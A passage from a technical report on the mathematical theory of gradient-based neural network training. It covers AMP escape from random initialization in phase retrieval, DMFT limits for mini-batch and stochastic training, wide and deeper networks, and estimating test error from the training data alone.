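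When the label y is φ(z) plus noise, and the slope of φ is bounded away from zero on every bounded interval, the search is short, and it is enough for n/d to exceed some power of log n. In phase retrieval the search takes about log d steps. Errors along u grow by the same factor as the overlap, 1 + 4η, at each step, and by a factor of about √d over the whole search. The paper's general method therefore needs about d² examples for phase retrieval. The 2019 proof needs fewer because it uses special properties of Gaussian inputs.

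Other proofs reach order d examples, up to logarithmic factors, by changing the training procedure. Montanari and Wang summarise three of them:

- Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, train on single-index polynomials by stochastic gradient descent, which uses only some of the examples at each step. They repeat examples instead of drawing new ones every time.
- Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, also use stochastic gradient descent with repeated examples for polynomial targets.
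- Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2025 proof discussed earlier, train the layers one after the other.

None of these results locates a threshold. The predicted threshold for a GeLU neuron on phase retrieval is only 12 times that of the best spectral method. For d = 10,000, log d is about 9, so a single factor of log d is nearly as large as that ratio, and the proofs may involve higher powers of log d.

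### AMP from a random start

Mathematicians have followed the escape at a constant ratio and obtained the exact threshold only for AMP. *Approximate message passing from random initialization with applications to Z₂ synchronization* (2023) was an earlier step. Z₂ synchronization is the task of recovering a list of signs (+1 or −1) from noisy measurements of their pairwise products. As in phase retrieval, reversing all the signs leaves the data unchanged, so a random start gives almost no information about the answer.

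Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, treat AMP with the best possible functions for the label y = z². They prove the following, with probability tending to 1 as d grows:

- For any fixed ratio δ above 1/2 other than about 1.13, AMP reaches a constant overlap within order log d steps.
- If δ is between 1/2 and about 1.13, the overlap then settles at a value below 1. This value tends to about 0.92 as δ approaches 1.13 from below. The description stays accurate for up to n^(1/3) steps, apart from logarithmic factors.
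- If δ is above 1.13, AMP comes as close to perfect overlap as desired within order log d steps.

A spectral start gives the same two thresholds, so for AMP a random start costs only the extra log d steps.

Scale the iterates so that the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, and let ρ(t) be the coefficient of the latent direction. The overlap is then |ρ|/√(1 + ρ²). In the early steps,

ρ(t+1) ≈ √(2δ) ρ(t) + φ(t),

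where φ(t) is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 5/d, given the earlier values of ρ. The factor √(2δ) exceeds 1 exactly when δ is above 1/2. State evolution omits φ(t) because it vanishes as d grows, but at this stage ρ(t) is equally small.

The fluctuations turn out to matter more than the starting point. If we solve the recursion, ρ(t) is approximately (2δ)^(t/2) times a Gaussian number with variance

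(1/d) · [1 + 5/(2δ − 1)].

The 1 in the bracket comes from the random start, and the other term comes from the fluctuations. At δ = 1 the variance is 6/d, so the start contributes only a sixth of it. Because the fluctuations contribute the rest, AMP would escape even from a point exactly perpendicular to u. For d = 10,000, the Gaussian number is typically about 0.024, and ρ reaches 0.5 after about nine steps.

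The fluctuations could also cancel the starting overlap. To show that this is unlikely, Chen and colleagues use an anti-concentration argument, as the 2023 work on random starts did. Such an argument bounds the probability that a random quantity falls into a very small interval. A mean-zero Gaussian variable, for instance, has only a 0.8% chance of lying within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. Once |ρ| has grown from order n^(−1/2) to order n^(−1/4), it dominates the fluctuations and grows steadily. When it reaches a constant size, ordinary state evolution applies.

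To control the errors, Chen and colleagues draw independent Gaussian vectors, then build both the iterates and the data matrix from them. Each iterate is exactly the sum of a multiple of the latent direction, a combination of at most t Gaussian vectors, and a residual. The coefficients depend on the Gaussian vectors in a complicated way, but averages over the coordinates remain predictable because there are far fewer coefficients (about t) than coordinates (d).

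The residual arises because the Onsager correction does not perfectly cancel the memory of earlier steps at finite n. Bounding the residual directly works only for a small multiple of log n steps, so Chen and colleagues subtract its leading part, a combination of earlier iterates, and bound the remainder. During the early growth, each step multiplies this remainder by about 1 (L in the simple error model above) and the signal by √(2δ) (g in that model), so the signal outgrows the error.

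The theorem still describes only how the step count and the errors scale. Its bound on the residual contains (log n)^12, which is about 4 × 10^11 for n = 10,000, far more than the length of the iterate. The evidence that the predictions hold at practical sizes comes from simulations, whose overlaps match the predicted ones.

### What is missing for gradient descent

Parts of this proof should carry over to gradient descent. The conversion between gradient descent and AMP is exact at every n and d, and Chen and colleagues develop their decomposition for general functions in single-index models. Over log d steps, the number of Gaussian vectors would still be much smaller than d. Fluctuations of order 1/√d should also push a network's weights away from zero overlap, as they do for AMP.

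The error control is harder to transfer. In the AMP that Chen and colleagues analyse, each function depends only on the latest iterate and, where needed, the labels. When we rewrite gradient descent as AMP, the functions depend on all earlier iterates, so the number of corrections grows with t. Their remainder also grows by a factor of about 1 at each step because of the functions and scaling they chose. For a GeLU neuron with the Huber loss, no one has shown that errors grow more slowly than the overlap. Showing this would be especially hard close to δ_NN, where the overlap grows by only slightly more than a factor of 1 at each step.

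Gradient descent also has to reach the saddle before it can escape. In early training, AMP on phase retrieval is nearly a power iteration with a fixed matrix, but a network's Hessian changes while the network fits its examples. Montanari and Wang assume that the DMFT process converges as t goes to infinity, and they take this limit after sending d to infinity. A full proof would have to show that the weights settle in much less time than the escape takes, and that the Hessian then stays nearly constant while the overlap grows.

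The weights could also leave the saddle along other directions. Montanari and Wang note that the Hessian may have isolated eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are unrelated to the hard directions. If such an eigenvalue is negative, deviations along its eigenvector also grow, and they could move the weights away from the saddle before the overlap becomes large. The argument for very small initial weights in an earlier section avoids most of these difficulties, because training is then almost linear for order log d steps, but it applies only to that initialization.

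Showing that gradient descent fails below δ_NN would require another argument. The Hessian theorem excludes an informative eigenvector at every sufficiently late fixed step, but a proof of failure would have to exclude one for at least log d steps. Montanari and Wang list how the Hessian relates to later training as an open problem. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still left the exact thresholds of randomly initialized first-order methods other than AMP to future work.

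## Do the results hold for mini-batches, more trained layers, wider layers and other data?

Most theorems so far concern full-batch training of a single layer of fixed width, with independent Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation function. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions, usually one at a time. The same method works for mini-batches and additional trained layers, though the equations change. It does not work when the width is proportional to the input dimension, and results for such networks come mainly from random matrix theory.

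### Batches that are a fixed fraction of the data

Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient on a random batch of examples. Gerbelot, Troiani and colleagues (2022), in *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods*, model this by giving each example, at each step, an independent selector χ(t) that is 1 with probability b and 0 otherwise. A batch then contains about bn of the n examples.

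The selectors do not depend on the data matrix, so the conditioning argument can treat them like label noise. Gerbelot and colleagues apply conditioning directly to the training path, without first constructing an AMP algorithm, and the same proof covers momentum methods and added thermal noise. In the limiting equations, χ(s)r(s)/b replaces the gradient coefficient r(s):

V(t) = W(t) − (η/δ) Σ_{s<t} R_θ(t,s) χ(s) r(s)/b.

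With mini-batches, an example's memory term includes only the steps that used it. The factor χ/b has mean 1, so sampling doesn't bias the gradient, but it multiplies the variance of the noise G(t) by 1/b.

The linear neuron from the earlier worked example shows the effect. It had δ = 2, η = 1/2 and labels of zero, and one full-batch step gave a test error of 0.375. With b = 1/2, the variance of G(0) doubles to 1, and the test error after one step is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The examples in the batch have an average error of 0.25. The others have an average error of 0.5, the same as new examples, because they have not yet influenced the weights. A second half-batch step lowers the test error to 0.297, which is better than the 0.375 from one full-batch step that takes the same computation. Two full-batch steps lower it further, to 0.227, but take twice the computation.

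The theorem requires b to stay fixed as n grows. With a batch of 32 examples, b goes to zero and the noise grows without limit unless the step size shrinks. One pass through the data also takes a number of steps that grows with n, while the theorem covers only a fixed number of steps.

### Batches of a few examples

*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Multi-Index Models* (Fan and Wang, 2026) covers batches that are a vanishing fraction of the data, down to a single example. In the single-example case, a step on example i changes that example's pre-activation by −η r_i ‖x_i‖², or about −ηd r_i. This change stays of order one if η = c/d for a constant c. Time is then naturally measured in epochs of n steps.

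During an epoch, training picks some examples several times and others not at all. In the limit, the picks of a typical example form a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of one per epoch. After one epoch, training has never picked 37% of the examples, has picked 37% once and has picked 26% more than once. The equation for a typical example becomes

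V(t) = W(t) − c Σ_{picks s≤t} R_θ(t,s) r(s),

where r(s) is the gradient coefficient just before the pick. V(t) changes continuously between picks and jumps by −c r(s) at each one. For a linear neuron with half the squared error as its loss and c = 1, the jump makes the prediction equal to the label. Other examples then gradually pull it away again.

The reduction to AMP handles only a fixed number of steps, but an epoch has n steps. As in the proof for gradient flow, Fan and Wang analyse a process that recomputes its gradients only at the start of each short time interval, and then let the intervals shrink. Because of the jumps, the response of r(t) to a perturbation at one exact moment is also no longer an ordinary function, so they instead define the response to a whole path of perturbations.

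If one measures time in epochs, the limit depends on the batch size only through its ratio to the step size, provided the batch is a vanishing fraction of the data. In simulations with n = 8,000 and d = 10,000, batches of 1 and 20 examples gave nearly the same overlaps.

Fan and Wang also show that training with small batches keeps the benefit of reusing data. For a single easy direction and a suitable activation function, the overlap becomes non-zero within any fixed fraction of an epoch, at every sample ratio δ. If the information exponent is above 1, this early progress comes from examples that have already been picked twice, which are about 0.5% of all examples after a tenth of an epoch. When an example is picked a second time, its pre-activation contains its label, as in the second step of full-batch training. Hard directions should still not be learned in any fixed number of epochs,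 because picking examples independently of the data cannot add information about a latent projection.

### When sampling noise matters

Stochastic gradient flow replaces the random picks with continuous Gaussian noise. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, derive the DMFT equations for this flow, in which a Brownian motion drives the pre-activation of each example. The noise strength depends on a temperature τ, the ratio of step size to batch size. For single-example batches, τ equals the constant c above.

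For linear regression the equations simplify to a formula for the training error L(t):

L(t) = L_0(t) + τ ∫_0^t H(t−s) L(s) ds.

L_0 is the training error without sampling noise, and H is a positive, decreasing function computable from the Marchenko–Pastur law. L appears on both sides because the sampling noise is proportional to the current training error. The integral of H over all times is 1/2, so if δ > 1 and the labels are noisy, the training error settles at L_0(∞)/(1 − τ/2). This is 11% above L_0(∞) for τ = 0.2 and twice L_0(∞) for τ = 1, and for τ of 2 or more the error never settles. If δ < 1, the model can fit every label, so for τ below 2 the training error and the sampling noise both go to zero.

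Stochastic gradient flow exactly matches stochastic gradient descent only in some respects. For a linear neuron with the squared loss, Fan and Wang show that the two have the same overlaps and training errors, because these depend only on the mean and covariance of the picks. They also trained single nonlinear neurons with the Huber loss and a large step size, c = 3, for four epochs, then switched to ordinary gradient flow until convergence. With tanh activation, the two methods differed during the four epochs but ended with similar overlaps. With sine activation, the difference persisted, and stochastic gradient descent finished with the higher overlap. Random picks can therefore lead training to a different minimum of the loss, but two examples are too few to show when this happens.

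At c = 0.5 the two methods already agreed closely in the tanh example, and as c goes to zero both become ordinary gradient flow. Nishiyama and Imaizumi also found that their equations agreed well with stochastic gradient descent for logistic regression with d = 1,024, n = 2,048 and batches of 10. For nonlinear models, their proof covers only a limited training time, which shortens as τ increases, while Fan and Wang's result holds for any fixed number of epochs.

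Both papers leave very long training to future work, so it is unclear whether sampling noise raises or lowers δ_NN, the sample ratio that gradient descent needs to find hard directions.

### Training the deeper layers

Training the output weights a_j as well as the first layer breaks the direct reduction to AMP. A first-order method may apply functions to each example separately, but the update of an output weight averages over all of them:

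a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) − (η/(nm)) Σ_i ℓ′(y_i, f(x_i)) σ(v_ij),

where v_ij is the pre-activation of neuron j on example i. The next gradient coefficient of every example contains a_j(t+1), so it depends on the pre-activations of all the other examples. In a deeper network, every layer after the first causes the same problem.

Han and Imaizumi solve this for networks of any fixed depth and width. They train all layers by full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, with labels from a single-index model. Their solution uses the fact that the deeper layers have only a fixed number of weights. Each update to these weights is an average over n examples, so they converge to deterministic values. The md weights in the first layer keep their random fluctuations.

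Suppose the linear neuron has y = z, δ = 2 and η = 1/2, and its output weight a is trained along with the first layer, starting from a = 1. The first step moves a to 1 − ½E[(v − z)v] = 0.5, with a typical deviation of 0.009 when n = 10,000. By contrast, the sampling noise in a first-layer weight, multiplied by √d as before, has a standard deviation of 0.5 however large n and d are.

Han and Imaizumi's iterative reduction alternates between the two kinds of weights:

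1. Replace the deeper weights at the current step with their deterministic limits. This defines an auxiliary first-order method that treats each example separately.
2. Use state evolution to find the distribution of its pre-activations.
3. Average over this distribution to find the limits of the deeper weights at the next step.
4. Use these limits to define the next step of the auxiliary method, and repeat.

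Actual gradient descent differs slightly from the auxiliary method at every step, so the proof must also show that the differences stay small. The usual form of state evolution controls averages as n goes to infinity, which is not strong enough for this. Han and Imaizumi use a version that bounds the error at finite n for individual coordinates and examples, which ensures that no single entry becomes too large.

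The theorem gives the training and test errors, and it leads to an estimator of the test error, which the next section describes. It also shows that the trained first layer acts on a new input x as if it projected x onto an "effective signal" and added Gaussian noise. The effective signal is a linear combination of the latent direction and the starting weights. For the linear neuron after one step, the pre-activation is ½⟨w(0), x⟩ + ½z plus noise of variance 0.25.

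Han and Imaizumi conclude that the learned function is again single-index, even when the network's architecture does not match the target. They use the term loosely, since the effective signal has one column per neuron and contains the starting weights. The result implies that the unknown latent direction affects the prediction only through z, but it doesn't guarantee that z has a non-zero coefficient. For a hard direction, the coefficient stays at zero for any fixed number of steps, because the earlier argument still holds when the deeper weights are deterministic.

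### Width proportional to the input dimension

All these proofs need the number of neurons m to stay fixed as the dimension d grows. State evolution describes the network by m × m covariance matrices, whose entries converge because each is an average over d coordinates. When m grows in proportion to d, small errors in the entries can add up to a large error in the whole matrix. For example, at a random start with m = d, the overlap between two neurons is only about 1/√d, but the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix range from 0 to 4, while those of the identity all equal 1.

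Gaussian conditioning also fails when the layer is too wide, because it needs training to reveal the data along only a few input directions. When m = d, the starting weight vectors span the input space, so the first set of pre-activations determines the entire data matrix and no randomness remains. Montanari and Urbani avoided this problem by sending the width to infinity only after n and d.

When n, d and m grow together, the exact results rely mainly on random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues and singular values of large matrices. So far, these results cover one or two gradient steps, or networks with linear or quadratic activation functions.

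#### One gradient step

Ba and colleagues (2022) took one gradient step on the first layer and then fitted the output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Without the gradient step, the first layer stays random and the network learns only the linear part of the target. With it, the weight vector of neuron j changes by approximately a constant times

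η a_j β̂, with β̂ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i.

As in a narrow network, every neuron moves along the same vector, so the change in the weight matrix has rank close to one and adds at most one outlier to the matrix's singular values. The target must again have a linear component.

The outcome also depends on the step size. In the usual scaling for such wide networks, the prediction is Σ_j a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with output weights of size about 1/√m and a step size proportional to m^α for some α below 1/2. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) reports earlier work in which the training and test errors change form at α = 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, with the network moving further from equivalence with a purely linear fit at each value. Cui and colleagues (2024) calculated the test error after one large step and found that the network can then learn nonlinear functions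 of the input's projection on the gradient direction, but is still limited to that one direction.

#### Two gradient steps

Moniri and Hassani add a second step on the first layer. With step sizes proportional to m^α₁ and m^α₂, the number of outliers that emerge, each corresponding to a learned direction, is the integer part of

α₂ / (1/2 − α₁).

If both exponents equal 0.2, the number is 0. It is 1 when both are 0.25 and 4 when both are 0.4.

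A rough calculation explains the formula. The first step shifts the pre-activation of neuron j on example i by an amount proportional to m^α₁ a_j ⟨β̂, x_i⟩. Expanding σ′ in powers of this shift gives the second update as a sum of approximately rank-one terms. In the k-th term, every neuron moves along the average of y_i ⟨β̂, x_i⟩^k x_i. Since a_j is about 1/√m, this term has size m^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)), which does not vanish if k ≤ α₂/(1/2 − α₁).

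The same expansion shows why reusing the batch matters. If both steps use the same examples, ⟨β̂, x_i⟩ includes the example's own contribution y_i‖x_i‖²/n ≈ y_i/δ, so the k-th term contains the label to the power k + 1. For the target He_3, the first power of the label correlated with z is the cube, so k must reach 2. By this estimate, if the two step-size exponents are equal, they must be at least 1/3. With a fresh batch, ⟨β̂, x_i⟩ doesn't contain y_i in this way, and Moniri and Hassani find that the network remains limited to directions with information exponent 1. Reuse therefore works by the same mechanism in wide networks as in narrow ones, but only if the steps are large enough.

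The two-step analysis keeps the output weights fixed, assumes polynomial activation functions and targets, and uses a loss that rewards correlation between outputs and labels. Extending it to many steps would require tracking how each new set of outliers changes the next gradient.

#### Linear networks over the whole of training

One can follow training from start to finish if the activation function is linear. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) study a network with prediction UVᵀx, where the label is a vector and the input, hidden and output dimensions all grow in proportion. The network must learn a matrix C, the average product of labels and inputs, and the number of relevant directions in C is proportional to d. They combine a known closed-form solution of gradient flow with random matrix theory.

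If the starting weights are very small, with squared size proportional to ρ, training has two phases:

- **Alignment.** At times of order 1, the singular directions of UVᵀ align with those of C. The singular values stay near zero and the loss stays at its starting value.
- **Learning.** At time s log(1/ρ), the network has learned the singular values of C above 1/(2s), as far as its width allows, and the loss falls.

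The second time scale follows from the early equations, which are nearly linear while the weights are small. Along a direction with singular value λ, both layers grow like √ρ e^(λt), so their product is about ρe^(2λt) and reaches order one at time log(1/ρ)/(2λ). For ρ = 10⁻⁸, a direction with λ = 2 appears at about time 4.6 and one with λ = 0.5 at about time 18.4. In simulations with d = 500 and 375 hidden neurons, the alignment and loss curves approached these predictions as ρ decreased.

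The weights can therefore make progress while the loss stays flat. However, the result does not address generalisation. Martin and colleagues assume whitened inputs, meaning that the inputs' sample covariance matrix is exactly the identity, which requires at least d examples. They study how the network learns the matrix C, not how well C reflects the distribution of new data. The linear activation also excludes the nonlinear targets, such as phase retrieval, that the rest of this report covers.

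### Inputs that are not Gaussian or not independent

The conditioning argument needs Gaussian entries, but its conclusions hold more widely. Han and Imaizumi allow any independent entries with mean 0, equal variances and sub-Gaussian tails (no heavier than a Gaussian's), as do Nishiyama and Imaizumi. Fan and Wang require bounded moments instead. Random signs, for example, give the same limits as Gaussian entries. This property, called universality, is plausible because a pre-activation is a sum of d small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Nishiyama and Imaizumi's proof relies on an existing universality theorem for AMP.

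The argument fails if a few coordinates dominate the sum. Suppose the inputs are random signs and the latent direction is the first coordinate axis. Then z is always +1 or −1, and in phase retrieval every label equals 1, so the data contain no information about the direction. If the latent direction's entries are all of similar size, z is nearly Gaussian and the usual theory applies. Fan and Wang's assumptions exclude the coordinate-axis case by requiring the rescaled entries of the latent directions to have a limiting distribution with convergent moments.

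Correlated inputs need a different extension. A Gaussian input with covariance matrix Σ has the form x = Σ^(1/2)g, where g has independent entries, so ⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨Σ^(1/2)w, g⟩. Gerbelot and colleagues therefore work with the transformed weights Σ^(1/2)w. A penalty on the original weights mixes the coordinates of the transformed weights, so they prove a version of the theorem for functions that do not act on each coordinate separately. The limiting equation for the weights generally remains d-dimensional because no single coordinate is typical of the rest.

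Their update is gradient descent on the transformed weights, which minimises the same loss as gradient descent on w but follows a different path. In the transformed coordinates, gradient descent on w multiplies the data gradient by Σ, which speeds up learning along the directions in which the inputs vary most. AMP with non-separable functions should be able to include a fixed linear map like this, but the algorithm in their example does not use one.

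The universality theorems require inputs with independent entries, and the theorem for correlated inputs requires them to be Gaussian, so none of these theorems covers inputs that are both correlated and non-Gaussian, such as the pixels of an image.

### Activation functions with kinks

The derivative of ReLU jumps at zero, and so do the gradient coefficients that contain it. Fan and Wang's theorem requires these coefficients to have two continuous derivatives, so it excludes ReLU, as Montanari and Wang's does.

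*On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers* identifies what goes wrong in AMP when a function has jumps. The Onsager coefficient comes from Stein's lemma, which needs an extra term in this case:

E[G f(G)] = Var(G) · (E[f′(G)] + Σ (size of jump) × (density of G at the jump)).

For the step function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it, the ordinary derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the usual formula gives an Onsager coefficient of 0. For a standard Gaussian input, the correct coefficient is the Gaussian density at zero, 0.399. Using 0 would leave the iterates non-Gaussian.

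The paper proves that state evolution holds for functions with finitely many jumps when AMP uses the corrected coefficient. The proof replaces each jump with a steep ramp, to which the Lipschitz theorem applies. The two versions of the algorithm differ substantially only at coordinates close to a jump, and only a small fraction of coordinates are that close because the limiting distribution has a bounded density. In simulations of a decoder that rounds each coordinate to the nearest allowed value, AMP failed with the usual coefficient of zero and followed state evolution with the corrected one.

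The theorem covers the recovery of a vector from noisy linear measurements, using functions of one variable that are fixed in advance. It does not apply directly to a ReLU network, where the size of the jump in a gradient coefficient depends on the label and on the other neurons. The paper notes that the framework behind Yang's 2019 theorem already allows jumps, because it can define the correction through the correlation E[G f(G)] instead of a derivative. The DMFT equations for ReLU should then need the same extra term in the response kernel R_ℓ, which contains the derivative of the gradient coefficients.

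The Hessian analysis is harder to repair for ReLU. For one ReLU neuron with a convex loss, the second derivative σ″ is zero away from the kink, so the term that produced negative curvature disappears and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues wherever it exists. Montanari and Wang nevertheless saw a ReLU neuron learn phase retrieval after an initial period of overfitting. The effective negative curvature must therefore come from examples whose pre-activations change sign as the weights move, which the Hessian at a single point does not capture.

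## Can the test error be computed from the training data alone?

The DMFT equations predict the test error at every step, but solving them requires the link function, which is unknown for real data. Han and Imaizumi leave gradient descent unchanged and estimate its test error from quantities that training already produces. *Decoupled Descent* (Lovig, 2026) instead changes the update so that the training error tracks the test error.

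### Correcting the pre-activations of gradient descent

In the DMFT equations, a training example's pre-activation V(t) equals W(t), which is distributed like the pre-activation of a new input, minus the memory term. Training supplies V_i(t) and the earlier gradient coefficients r_i(s) for every example i. Given an estimate R̂_θ of the response kernel, one can therefore add the memory term back:

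Ŵ_i(t) = V_i(t) + (η/δ) Σ_{s<t} R̂_θ(t,s) r_i(s).

The estimated test error is the average of ℓ(y_i, f(Ŵ_i(t))) over the n training examples.

Written with the kernels defined earlier, Han and Imaizumi's procedure for estimating R_θ has four parts at each step t:

1. For each example, compute D_i(t), the m × m matrix of derivatives of its gradient coefficients with respect to its own pre-activations.
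2. Use the chain rule to find J_i(t,s), the response of r_i(t) to a change in W_i(s). This gives J_i(t,t) = D_i(t) and, for s < t, J_i(t,s) = −(η/δ) D_i(t) Σ_{s≤u<t} R̂_θ(t,u) J_i(u,s).
3. Average J_i(t,s) over the examples to get R̂_ℓ(t,s).
4. Set R̂_θ(t+1,t) to the identity matrix and, for s < t, set R̂_θ(t+1,s) = R̂_θ(t,s) − η Σ_{s<u≤t} R̂_ℓ(t,u) R̂_θ(u,s).

In the earlier linear-neuron example, the correction after one step adds a quarter of the starting pre-activation. This raises the average squared error on the training examples from 0.1875 to 0.375, which equals the test error.

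The procedure uses neither the link function nor the latent directions. For a neuron with σ(v) = v² and half the squared error as its loss, r = 2v(v² − y), so D_i(t) = 6v² − 2y, which contains the observed label but not the function that generated it. The latent directions affect the weights, but the trained weights already include that effect.

The idea comes from simpler models. In *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, Bellec and Tan (2024) estimated the test error of each iterate and stopped where the estimate was lowest. In *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, Han and Xu (2024) estimated the Onsager coefficients of gradient descent from the data. Han and Imaizumi extend the method to the multi-layer networks that their state evolution theorem covers. Under the same assumptions, they prove that the estimate converges to the test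 error at every fixed step, even if training has not converged.

### How well the estimate works

Their main simulations use 300 examples in 600 dimensions, so δ = 0.5. The label is tanh(z) plus noise of variance 1/4, and the networks have 2, 3 or 5 layers of width 10 with sigmoid activations. Over 70 steps and 120 repetitions, the average estimate stayed close to the true test error in all three networks. In the two-layer network, the test error began to rise around step 40 and the estimate rose with it, so the estimate could have been used to decide when to stop training. The results were similar when the input entries came from a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the theorem allows.

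Two other tests show where the method fails. When Han and Imaizumi raised the width to 10%, 20% and 50% of the number of examples, the estimate moved increasingly far from the true error. With ReLU, setting the second derivative σ″ to zero made the estimate unstable, and its average moved away from the test error. This is consistent with the extra term that the jump in σ′ should add to the response kernel. A smoothed ReLU with a continuous first derivative did not cause this problem.

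The method needs no extra training runs, but it takes a lot of memory and computation. A direct implementation stores an m × m response matrix for every example and every pair of steps. For 300 examples, 10 neurons and 70 steps, that is about 75 million numbers, compared with 180,000 in the training inputs. The computation also grows quickly with the width, so Han and Imaizumi ran only 30 repetitions for their wide networks.

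### Building the correction into training

For one neuron with a fixed output weight, ordinary gradient descent is

p_i(t) = ⟨w(t), x_i⟩,

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/n) Σ_i r_i(t) x_i,

where r_i(t) is the gradient coefficient evaluated at p_i(t). In the same units, the basic version of Lovig's decoupled descent is

p_i(t) = ⟨w(t), x_i⟩ + (η/δ) Σ_{s<t} r_i(s),

w(t+1) = w(t) − (η/n) Σ_i r_i(t) x_i + η c(t) w(t),

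where c(t) is the average over examples of the derivative of r_i(t) with respect to p_i(t). With several neurons, c(t) is an m × m matrix.

Both added terms are Onsager corrections. The sum in the first line cancels each example's contributions to its own pre-activation. The term ηc(t)w(t) cancels the part of the gradient that arises because the training pre-activations depend on the current weights. In ordinary gradient descent, this part rescales each example's earlier contributions at every step, so correcting for them requires a full response kernel. Because decoupled descent cancels this part, the earlier contributions keep their original size and a running sum is enough to correct for them.

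Lovig proves that training and test error agree for Gaussian mixtures. Each input is one of a fixed number of cluster centres plus independent Gaussian noise, and the label depends only on the cluster. Given the clusters, the labels are independent of the noise, so AMP can use the labels as side information. By state evolution, p_i(t) then has the same distribution as the pre-activation of a new input from the same cluster. The average training and test losses therefore agree in the limit at every fixed step, under smoothness and boundedness conditions on the loss and the network.

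"Training error" here means the loss at the corrected pre-activations p_i(t), not the loss of the network's actual outputs on the training examples. The two losses differ, for example, for the linear neuron with zero labels, δ = 2 and η = 1/2. All the errors start at 1 and have the following values after one step.

| Method | Training error, uncorrected | Training error, corrected | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
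| Gradient descent | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Decoupled descent | 0.688 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The correction makes the training error match the test error in both rows, but decoupled descent has made the network worse. In this example, the network can improve only by shrinking its weights, and the term ηc(t)w(t) cancels the shrinkage. Lovig saw the same problem in simulations with all labels equal to zero, where the training and test errors agreed while both exploded. A damped version of the algorithm multiplies the weights by a factor below 1 at every step, and one can choose the factor by comparing training errors.

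### Experiments with decoupled descent

The first experiment is an XOR problem with n = d = 1,000. Two clusters with label 0 lie at distance λ from the origin in opposite directions, and two clusters with label 1 lie at the same distance along a perpendicular line. The noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. The model multiplies two pre-activations and passes their product through a sigmoid. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a constant guess of one half. Lovig ran each setting 20 times with a step size of 0.05 in the paper's units.

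- At λ = 1, gradient descent overfitted, while both errors of decoupled descent stayed near log 2.
- At λ = 4, decoupled descent kept the two errors together and reached a lower test error than gradient descent.
- At λ = 8, the two methods performed about equally well.

In further runs at λ = 4, Lovig compared damping factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the training error alone was enough to see the differences. Without damping (a factor of 1), the loss fell at first but rose later as the weights grew. A factor of 0.9 gave the best balance, and 0.8 held the weights back too much.

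The second experiment separates handwritten zeros from eights in the MNIST data set, with 800 training images of 784 pixels. Lovig scaled the images down and added independent noise to each pixel. The noise was zero half the time and otherwise took one of two opposite values. After scaling, a fully white pixel is only about one noise standard deviation brighter than a black one. The training and test errors stayed close for networks with 3, 9 and 27 tanh neurons over 20 repetitions. This is good evidence that the noise need not be Gaussian and that the images need not form a few tight clusters. It is weaker evidence about natural images, because the experiment adds the independent noise that the theory requires.

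The third experiment added no noise. Lovig trained a network with five hidden neurons to tell cats from dogs, using 800 examples from the CIFAR-10 data set. Each input consisted of 512 features from ResNet-18, a pretrained image network. Decoupled descent produced a smaller gap between training and test error than gradient descent did, but did not eliminate it.

Lovig also tried whitening the features, a linear transformation that removes their correlations. Whitening with the training covariance makes all of its eigenvalues equal to 1, so the data do not resemble independent Gaussian inputs, whose sample covariance would have eigenvalues from about 0.04 to 3.2 at this sample ratio. New Gaussian inputs transformed in the same way would have a variance about 2.8 times too large. Lovig's other whitening method uses the training and test inputs together, which reduces this mismatch but no longer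 relies on the training data alone.

### Comparison with a held-out validation set

The usual way to estimate test error is to set some examples aside. This makes training harder when data are scarce. If δ = 7 and one fifth of the examples go into a validation set, δ falls to 5.6 for training, below the predicted threshold of about 6 for a GeLU neuron on phase retrieval. A small validation set also gives a noisy estimate. With label noise of variance 1/4, the average squared noise fluctuates by about 0.046 over 60 held-out examples, compared with about 0.02 over all 300.

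A validation set requires only that its examples come from the same distribution as future data and have not influenced training.

| | Validation set | Han and Imaizumi's estimator | Decoupled descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used for training | some | all | all |
| Update rule | any | full-batch gradient descent | modified full-batch update |
| Inputs covered by theory | any distribution | independent entries with light tails | Gaussian mixtures |
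| Width | any | small compared with n | fixed as n and d grow |
| Extra cost | evaluating the held-out examples | responses for every pair of steps | steps about m times longer |

Correlated inputs are a more serious problem for the two corrections than non-Gaussian entries. An example's direct contribution to its own pre-activation is proportional to ‖x_i‖², which both corrections assume is close to d. They therefore add back twice as much as they should for an example with squared length d/2, and half as much as they should for one with squared length 2d. Using the actual lengths would fix the error in the direct contribution, but the indirect contributions through other examples also depend on the correlations between input coordinates.

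*Generalization Error Estimation for Primal-Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression* (Tan and Bellec, 2026) partly solves this problem for linear models by estimating the correction weights from the observed training path, without knowing the input covariance. Its guarantees mainly concern Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of steps. It also describes an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation along the training path, which avoids retraining but needs a smooth objective. For a neural network on real data, a small validation set is still the simplest way to check whether either correction can be trusted.

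### Does an accurate estimate help with hard directions?

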